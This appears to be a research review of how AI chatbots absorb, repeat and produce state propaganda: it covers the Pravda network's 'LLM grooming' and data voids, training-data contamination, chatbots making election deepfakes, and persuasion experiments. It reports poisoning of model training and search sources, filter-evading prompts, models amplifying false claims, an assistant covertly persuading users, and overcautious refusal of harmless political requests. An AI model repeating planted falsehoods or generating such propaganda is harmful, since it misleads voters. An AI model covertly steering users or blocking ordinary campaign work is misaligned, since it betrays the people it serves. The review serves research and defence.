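Fake likes are aimed at ranking algorithms as much as at readers. Since 2025, similar concerns have arisen about chatbots, mostly over the Pravda network, which EEAS tracks as Portal Kombat. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a network of 150 websites that republished Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and carried no original content. Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* puts the number of sites at nearly 300 in 2026. Hardly anyone reads them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites.

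The Pravda network publishes so much text for so few readers that the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the articles were meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming". It could work in two ways. Many chatbots search the web when they answer a question, so they may find a Pravda article and summarise it. Developers can stop this by blocking the network's domains. Developers may also include the articles in the web text they use to train new models, and a falsehood that a model learns in training is much harder to remove.

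A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, made the theory famous by reporting that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The test used 15 false stories that the network had spread since April 2022. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48 percent of answers and gave no clear answer in 18 percent. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan was promoting this work to potential funders, so his remark is better evidence of ambition than of success.

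Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times per chatbot and city. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, nearly all from Copilot, and only four of those answers used the link to support a falsehood.

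The obvious explanation for the gap is that the two studies asked different questions. NewsGuard asked only about stories the Pravda network had published. Alyukov and colleagues adapted five questions from NewsGuard's report, wrote three about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked, and wrote five about details so obscure that only Pravda sites seemed to cover them. No answer to the broad questions cited a Pravda site, compared with 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of 160 answers to the obscure ones.

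But the choice of questions can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 21 answers that supported a falsehood had been responses to NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been 21/160, or 13 percent, far below 33 percent. The choice of chatbots, and changes to them in the weeks between the two tests, may explain some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or scoring rules, used questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. If they are right about the scoring, the 33 percent figure is too high even for the questions and chatbots NewsGuard tested.

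Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users come across Russian propaganda, since neither team sampled the questions that people really ask. The smaller figure is based on 416 answers, but these came from only 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots gave almost the same answer each time a question was repeated, so the repeats added little evidence.

Alyukov and colleagues explain their result by data voids, questions on which so little reliable material exists online that planted material dominates the answers. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites should have turned up in answers of every kind. The sites turned up only where there was little else to cite. This is good evidence that Pravda has not changed what chatbots generally present as true. It supports the study's subtitle less well, which attributes the references to information gaps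 and "not manipulation", because filling a gap can be a form of manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) even describes LLM grooming as targeting data voids, and Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, sees no contradiction between the two studies for much the same reason.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it, and would concentrate on obscure subjects if it were designed to fill voids. That is a fair point about intent, but a network of that size will fill many voids even if that is not its purpose, and a false answer misinforms the user whether or not anyone planned it.

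Later tests fit the view that the subject of the question matters most. NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims from the news in general. They repeated the claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). In January 2026 NewsGuard put the rate for 11 tools at more than 28 percent. But in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every one rejected the premise. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), on US elections, found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 percent of the time, though two hedged in about a fifth of their answers. The chatbots had plenty of news coverage to draw on for both the monastery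 and the common American election myths.

### Propaganda in training data

Most of the chatbots in the tests above could search the web, so their false answers could have come from training or from searching. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looks directly at a source of training data, Common Crawl, a public archive that releases roughly two billion web pages a month and supplies text for many AI models. The whole archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

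The increase is large, but the share is still tiny, at most one page in 50,000 even compared with a single month's release. DFRLab argues that small amounts can matter, citing an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. But that experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Changing a model's output about Ukraine is a different task, and probably a harder one, because the training data also includes many accurate articles on the subject.

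DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda reaches a finished model. The researchers used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which continues a text instead of answering questions. They entered the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model completed the rest. It reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model did not reproduce anything from a Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

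Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Their articles load through JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive had saved empty pages. It did capture a press release from the state broadcaster CGTN, which appeared on Glassbridge sites as ordinary text, and the model could reproduce it.

DFRLab could not run this test on Pravda, because most of the network's articles appeared after Llama's training data ended in December 2023. Its statement that training data "has already been compromised" is therefore true of the archive and of a few Russian and Chinese texts, but unproven for Pravda. A model's ability to recite an article also doesn't show that it will present the article's claims as true. A model that has memorised RT's story may be better able to identify it as a Kremlin claim when a user asks. To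 find out whether Pravda's articles change a model's answers, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their data included the network, then compare their answers.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. Such citations may also help a site indirectly, by lending it some credibility with readers and with software that ranks sources.

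### The Talarico video

Data voids can involve prominent subjects as well as neglected ones such as laboratories in Armenia. In October 2026 a Russia-linked operation produced one about a candidate in one of the most closely watched US elections.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. The man claimed to be a former pupil of Talarico, who had taught at the school named in the post, and the account used a real former pupil's name. The real former pupil told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) the next day that he was not the person in the video, that no such abuse had happened, and that Talarico had been a great teacher. He suspected that somebody had taken pictures from his Facebook page.

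The video was almost certainly made with AI. Lead Stories noted that the lips did not match the sound and the body was unnaturally still, and a detection tool rated the footage more than 99 percent likely to be artificial. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, also judged it likely to be AI-generated, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Graphika and other researchers attributed it to Storm-1516, a Russian network known for staged whistleblowers. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the network's earlier work. The attribution is likely but not certain, because it rests on the video's style and on who spread it.

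The video had over 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares.

On the morning after the video came out, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did AI Overview, the summary Google shows above its search results, which cited sources that did not mention the matter. Neither company answered NewsGuard's request for comment. In September, both had announced safeguards for the midterm elections.

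The models cannot have learned this from training data in a day, so they must have picked it up from the web, directly or through other pages. The question was also hard. Someone had posted an accusation, so a bare "no" would have been wrong too. The right answer was that a video making the accusation had appeared and that its origin was unknown or suspect, but few reliable pages included this yet. Operators who invent an event have a head start of some hours over every fact-checker, and during those hours the data void exists because the operators created it. This is the main weakness in treating data voids and manipulation as alternatives.

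Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article and formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible, but there are no figures to support her point about audience. Neither Google nor Microsoft has said how many people asked about the claim, so only the audience on X is known. Brandt also acknowledges that Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots by accident.

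### Whether models refuse to make the material

Chatbots that reject a false claim when asked about it may still write a post or create an image making that claim. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested both behaviors between February and August 2026, and *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the results. The center asked six chatbots about common falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voting by noncitizens, and none endorsed them even under pressure. The chatbots did make small mistakes. Claude correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

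Tests with pictures, audio and video went much worse. Every tool the Center tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some tools quietly left out the incriminating detail instead of refusing, and in one case another company's tool added it. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes as AI-generated, including fakes they had made themselves. A California law now requires companies to put digital labels in the images their systems generate, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots do not look for them.

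The Center repeated the image test on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT now answered such requests with cartoons, and its faster version no longer removed a "fictional" mark that the slower version had kept. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Two generators became more permissive and one became stricter, which hardly justifies the title. The published account gives examples rather than success rates, so it shows that the safeguards fail but not how often.

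Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, supply rates, for text. Their benchmark draws on a system that collects about a million items a week from media and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts specific claims, scores how harmful each would be if it were false and widely believed, and discards those that a fact-checking model rates as true. Each week the benchmark takes 50 of the remaining claims and asks 17 models to write social media content promoting each one, with four framings that range from a plain request to an elaborate pretext. Another model then judges whether the response made the claim more harmful (amplified), restated it (preserved), weakened it (attenuated) or left it out. The headline score is

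integrity = 1 − (amplified + preserved) / all judged responses.

In July 2026 scores ran from 9.3 percent for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The Ministral models amplified more than 60 percent of the claims, inventing details that were not in the original propaganda. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol restated 44.5 percent of the claims and weakened another 35.4 percent, but amplified none. Newer models were not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for its predecessor. Across all the models, the plain request worked best, so an operator would have had little need to disguise it.

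Quelle and colleagues ran controls to test whether high integrity scores reflected caution about falsehoods or a broader refusal of political requests. Many high-scoring models refused to write posts about harmless political claims as well, which protects against propaganda but also blocks ordinary campaigners. All but one of the Chinese models complied less often with requests involving accurate claims critical of China than with those involving comparable harmless claims, by 55 to 78 percentage points. Political censorship would raise a model's score in much the same way as caution about falsehoods.

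The benchmark is also demanding, because the models had no web access and could not check a claim that was a few days old. Some of the claims were merely misleading or impossible to verify, and a person who asks for a post about an unverified news story is not necessarily running an influence operation. The judge agreed with human labels 92 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 9 percent from one of 91 percent but not to rank models a few points apart.

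An operator needs only one compliant model, so the average score across models hardly matters. Mistral's small models are free to download, and an operator can run them without any company seeing how they are used. Strict refusals at Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore push operators to other models more than they stop them. ChatGPT's refusal in 2025, for example, did not stop the Chinese police campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

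## Experiments on what AI adds to propaganda

A compliant model helps an operator only if it makes propaganda cheaper to produce or more persuasive. Most of the evidence on production comes from one Russian-linked website that was already running when it began using AI. The evidence on persuasion comes mostly from experiments that paid people to read articles or talk to chatbots, which is very different from scrolling through a feed.

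### A website before and after it adopted AI

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and articles taken from other outlets. These articles helped disguise more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. By 2025 the CopyCop operation was setting up hundreds of similar sites.

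The Clemson team had copied almost the whole archive before the exposure. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. Until 20 September, the site copied articles with few changes, mainly from RT and the hyper-partisan site The Gateway Pundit. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere, now mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other stray notes showed that the operators had told the model which political slant to take and had used it to rate the importance of possible source articles.

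After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. They tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The model's versions were therefore roughly as persuasive as the human-written articles that the site used to copy from partisan outlets.

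The evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics is weaker. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate what share *p*ᵢ of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and the researchers concluded that the site had become more diverse. But the average measures the mix of topics within each article. Two sites could each split their coverage evenly between crime and war and still have different averages. The average would be 0 if each article covered only one subject, and log 2, or 0.69, if every article covered both equally. A separate test does show that the subjects changed, because guns and crime appeared much more often after the switch, even after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

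The site changed its sources in the same weeks as its method, and the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October changed the news. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may also have reorganised in ways outsiders could not see. Pasting an article takes less work than having a model rewrite it, so the effort of writing cannot have been what limited the site's output. If AI caused the increase in output, it probably helped the operators choose articles and made more sources usable, since a model can translate a Russian report or add a cynical tone to a mainstream one.

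The figures also don't measure how much labour AI saved. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) gives a benchmark from before AI, when a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. DCWeekly averaged about 660 articles a week, but its staff size is unknown. The benchmark is also doubtful, because it works out at 2.5 pieces per person per week, while one Agency employee had to write more than 150 comments a shift. DCWeekly's purpose was to spread a small number of invented stories, but most of its extra articles were background, so publishing 2.4 times as much background does not mean that belief in those stories grew by the same factor.

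### AI-written articles against real propaganda

In an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared AI text with propaganda from real campaigns. They took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person judged the main claims on four topics without reading an article, and on the other two after reading an article on each. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

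| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Better instructions, and only the best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

Even this old model nearly matched the human propagandists, and with a little human help the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The last row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles. Even if all three articles on a topic were equally persuasive, one would score highest by chance. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could match this propaganda, but it is weak evidence that the model could write more persuasive articles.

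In the cost calculation that accompanied the 2023 forecast, a model breaks even when checking an article is 1/*p* times as fast as writing one, where *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. In this experiment, 16 of 18 drafts made the intended point. If that is enough to make a draft usable, 1/*p* is 1.125, so the model saves time if people can check articles more than 12.5% faster than they can write them.

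An increase of about 20 percentage points in agreement is very large, but most of these claims were obscure. Few Americans had a settled view on whether Saudi Arabia was helping to pay for the US border wall, and respondents answered immediately after reading an article that made the claim. Experiments on better-known subjects produced smaller effects.

### Persuasion by conversation

The 2023 forecast raised the possibility of chatbots that argue with people one to one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested such chatbots in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted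 nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

The strongest unmodified model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points more than the control. A version from August 2024, which the researchers believed to be the same size, moved it by 8.6 points, so the later training mattered. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Extra training for persuasion raised a small, freely available model, which an operator could run privately, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

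Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Most propaganda consists of posts and articles, so the effect of the message alone also matters. It must have moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two thirds as much as the conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The results may differ because a three-point difference is easy to miss without a very large sample.

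Tailoring messages to each reader added little to their persuasive effect in these studies. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and found no significant gain over untailored messages. The gain was 0.4 points in the much larger experiments of 2025. The personal profiling that the Chinese company GoLaxy advertised therefore looks less valuable, at least for wording an argument. Profiles might still help an operator decide whom to contact and about what, but these experiments did not test that because the researchers chose both in advance.

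Conversations with AI models also changed opinions about candidates, by much more in some countries than in others. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and the effect was stronger among people who had opposed that candidate. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. The shift in the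 US presidential race may have been smaller because voters already knew so much about Trump and Harris.

A shift of 3 points on such a scale could occur without anyone changing their vote, if everyone became slightly warmer towards a candidate they still intended to vote against. The American shift was still larger than political advertisements usually achieve. About a third of it, or roughly one point, remained a month later. In the British experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect lasted a month.

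### Persuasion and inaccuracy

The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. In the 2025 British experiments, telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence was 27 percent more effective than simply telling them to persuade, and it also outperformed storytelling and appeals to moral values. But it made the strongest models less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received this instruction, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system designed for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

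When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025): "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The more plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model asked for a great many facts runs short of true ones. Lin's team also found that models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

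A propagandist therefore does not need to lie to persuade people, and has little reason to check the model's claims. The participants did not check the claims themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes later experiments, which found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' belief that the persuader had lied.

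### Newer models against skilled people

That 2026 study also tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could outperform skilled humans. In its experiments on political opinion, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the issues and prepared in advance.

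| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed seems to explain most of the lead. The models replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to that length and pace, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Social media comments are short, so an AI persona there would lose the advantage of long answers. It would still argue about as well as a champion debater, and would cost far less than a troll farm employee.

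The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the same issues again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Because AI's effect lasted this long, it is unlikely to come only from participants trying to please the researchers. But an operator trying to influence an election would do better to reach people shortly before the vote, or repeatedly.

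Changing people's opinions and getting them to act turned out to be different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the increase came from people who already supported the cause, whereas the effect on opinions was mostly among those who did not. Of the eight approaches tested, the fact-heavy one changed opinions most but was least effective at getting signatures, though it still produced many.

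The researchers also reported no correlation between effects on opinion and effects on signing, but they had only 15 experimental conditions in one experiment and eight in the other. With 15, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The contrast between supporters and opponents is stronger evidence, and it suggests that experiments on opinion could underestimate what AI adds to campaigns such as the Internet Research Agency's rallies, which only needed people who already sympathised to turn up.

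### Coordinated AI agents

In all these experiments, people read one text or had one conversation at a time. A campaign can also work by making an opinion look common. People tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times, which is called the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) raises the concern that AI could strengthen campaigns that rely on such repetition.

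In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that AI swarms, groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and work towards a shared goal, could overcome the limits of earlier propaganda operations. Older bots were repetitive and bad at conversation, while human staff were convincing but slow and expensive. Language models with memory and access to social media accounts could avoid both problems. Each account could write in its own voice and join discussions at its own times, so none would look suspicious by itself, but together they would give the impression of a consensus. Real supporters could also post material an AI system wrote for them, which would make it even harder to tell genuine support from artificial support.

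A commercial operator used Claude to run personas in 2025, so part of this is already possible. There is much less evidence that an artificial consensus changes many minds.

Olejnik and colleagues built a simulated social network to study such campaigns. They ran it with 10,000 simulated users, then again with the same users and 1,000 AI operators, and repeated the comparison 13 times for each of two campaigns. One campaign tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to reduce trust in public institutions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators moved average opinion in the intended direction by 0.13 on Russia, 0.13 on eating insects and 0.34 on public institutions. They also ran the system with 100,000 users, but only to show that it worked at that size.

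The results are statistically significant, but this shows only that the simulation behaves consistently. A language model rated how persuasive each post was, and a formula turned the ratings into changes in belief, so once the simulated users saw enough of the campaign's posts, their beliefs were almost certain to shift somewhat in the intended direction. The same model wrote the propaganda, generated the users' posts and judged the effect. One account in eleven belonged to the campaign, a share that few real operations could reach across a whole platform. Olejnik and colleagues state that they are not estimating real-world persuasion. Simulations like this are more useful for testing detection methods, because the researchers know which accounts belong to the campaign.

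### From paid attention to ordinary use

The persuasion experiments guaranteed that people paid attention, which is what an operator finds hardest to get. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes in its summary of the study. On a social media feed, most users will scroll past a political post, and few will stay to argue with a stranger for nine minutes. The effect of a campaign on a whole population is roughly

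average effect = share of people who take in the message × effect on each of them,

and a paid experiment sets the first term close to 1.

A large field experiment measured both terms, though with a chatbot rather than a feed. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant and paid them to use it regularly. For one group, the assistant covertly argued against the user's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's views differ), which is barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot,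 these effects would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

The rarity of mentions of a basic income explains only part of this tenfold gap. Four in ten users in the first group never saw one, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic subjects. Using the persuasive assistant raised the share of people who received its arguments by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives about 0.035, close to the measured average. The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective because it reached twice as large a share of people, and its sustained argument moved each of them about five times as much as a passing mention did.

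The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas some of the covert mentions were weeks old. If the conversation's effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, it would be about 0.14 after a month, still four times the covert effect. Users also noticed the covert attempts. They were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased, and less willing to recommend it.

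Unlike the assistant in Velez and colleagues' study, a network of fake accounts can post about politics without waiting for a suitable conversation, and it doesn't have to keep its readers as customers. But the study had paid users who were reading answers to their own questions, and few operators of fake accounts can expect that much attention. People also rarely start political conversations themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, only weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting.

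The effect sizes in paid experiments therefore do not carry over to a social media feed. Comparisons between two texts should carry over better, because users can scroll past either one. If an AI article persuades as well as a human one in a survey, it probably does so online too, unless people are less likely to open it. The finding that AI can match human propaganda is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many people either would convince. The advantage of conversation is less certain to carry over, because it depends on people agreeing to talk. DCWeekly's increase in output does not have to be extrapolated from an experiment, because it happened in a real campaign, but its cause is less certain than it would be in an experiment.

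Better arguments also matter less than a larger audience. Suppose 1 percent of voters come across a post, a tenth of those read it, and it moves those readers by 7 points, as the AI-written messages in the British experiments did. The average effect on all voters would be 0.007 points. This average is proportional to both the post's persuasiveness and the number of people who see it. In the 2026 experiments, the models were about 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary members of the public, but the audiences for the Fish Food operation's tweets differed by a far larger factor.

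## Reach and effect in real elections

An operation that aims to influence an election has to reach voters, change what some of them think, and then change how or whether they vote. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. To study the whole sequence, researchers have to know what the same people saw, thought and did over several months. Two studies of the Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter came close to this, and they are still the main evidence about a real operation.

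### The Internet Research Agency's audience

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and October 2016 and asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts, everything posted in the eight months before the election by the accounts these users followed, and identified those from accounts that Twitter later linked to the Agency. They counted each of these posts as an exposure, though they could not tell whether the user had looked at it.

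About 63 percent of these users were exposed at least once, which suggests about 32 million people nationally. Most of the posts arrived through retweets by ordinary accounts, and a small number of users received nearly all of the posts. The averages in this table are calculated from the shares Eady and colleagues report and a total of roughly 676,000 Russian exposures.

| Respondents | Number of people | Share of Russian exposures | Average per person over eight months |
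|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 15 | 70% | about 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | about 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 1,346 | 2% | about 10 |

The 70 percent figure depends on 15 people, so it might have been rather different in another sample. The broader pattern is better supported. Nine in ten users had a Russian tweet in their timelines about once every three weeks, while in the last month of the campaign the average user received 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

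Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Because a null result can simply mean that a study was too small, they also calculated which effects they could rule out, and for 17 of 18 outcomes these were effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That bound is useful but not very tight. In a 2026 field experiment by Velez's team, an openly persuasive conversation with an AI assistant moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, so a campaign with a third of that effect could have gone undetected in the study by Eady and colleagues.

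On votes, the estimate was a change of −0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. Michigan was in fact closer, at about 0.2 points, but Hillary Clinton needed Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania together, so the widest of those three margins is still the right one to use. The comparison needs two corrections, however. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, and only about 21 percent of American adults used Twitter. The largest pro-Trump shift that the interval allows is therefore about

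2 × 0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 points of margin,

assuming that the effect was the same in every state, that Twitter users were as likely to vote as other people, and that nobody else was affected. A shift of that size could have decided Michigan but not Wisconsin or Pennsylvania, and Trump would have won without Michigan.

This makes it unlikely that the Agency's tweets decided the election, but the calculation leaves out the Agency's other work. Facebook, which had about 3.5 times as many American users as Twitter, estimated that up to 126 million people could have seen Agency material on its platform over two years. An average across all users could also hide an effect on one group, such as the Black Americans whom the Agency urged not to vote.

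### A second study, with 44 people

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used a different measure, counting people as having interacted with the Agency if they liked or retweeted one of its posts, followed one of its accounts, or followed somebody who mentioned one. The researchers had already surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again a month later, for an unrelated experiment. Twitter then gave them the identities of 4,256 Agency accounts.

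About 19 percent had done so at some point, but these interactions made up only 0.1 percent of their activity on Twitter. People who followed mainly politicians and commentators from their own side were the most likely to interact. Bail and colleagues found no significant effect on any of six outcomes, which included feelings about the other party, opinions on issues and the number of political accounts people followed.

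The main comparison was very small. To measure change, the researchers had to leave out everyone who had interacted with the Agency before the first survey, and only 44 people who first did so between the surveys remained, against 1,106 who never did. In a simple comparison of two groups of that size, the standard error is

√(1/44 + 1/1,106) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations.

A study normally has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.43 standard deviations. If the Agency's accounts had been as persuasive as the AI conversation in Velez's experiment, this study would have had about a one in three chance of missing the effect. A second analysis, covering February 2016 to April 2018, had 213 people in the exposed group and could detect effects half as large. It also detected no effect, but its only outcome was where people placed themselves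 between liberal and conservative, which rarely changes much.

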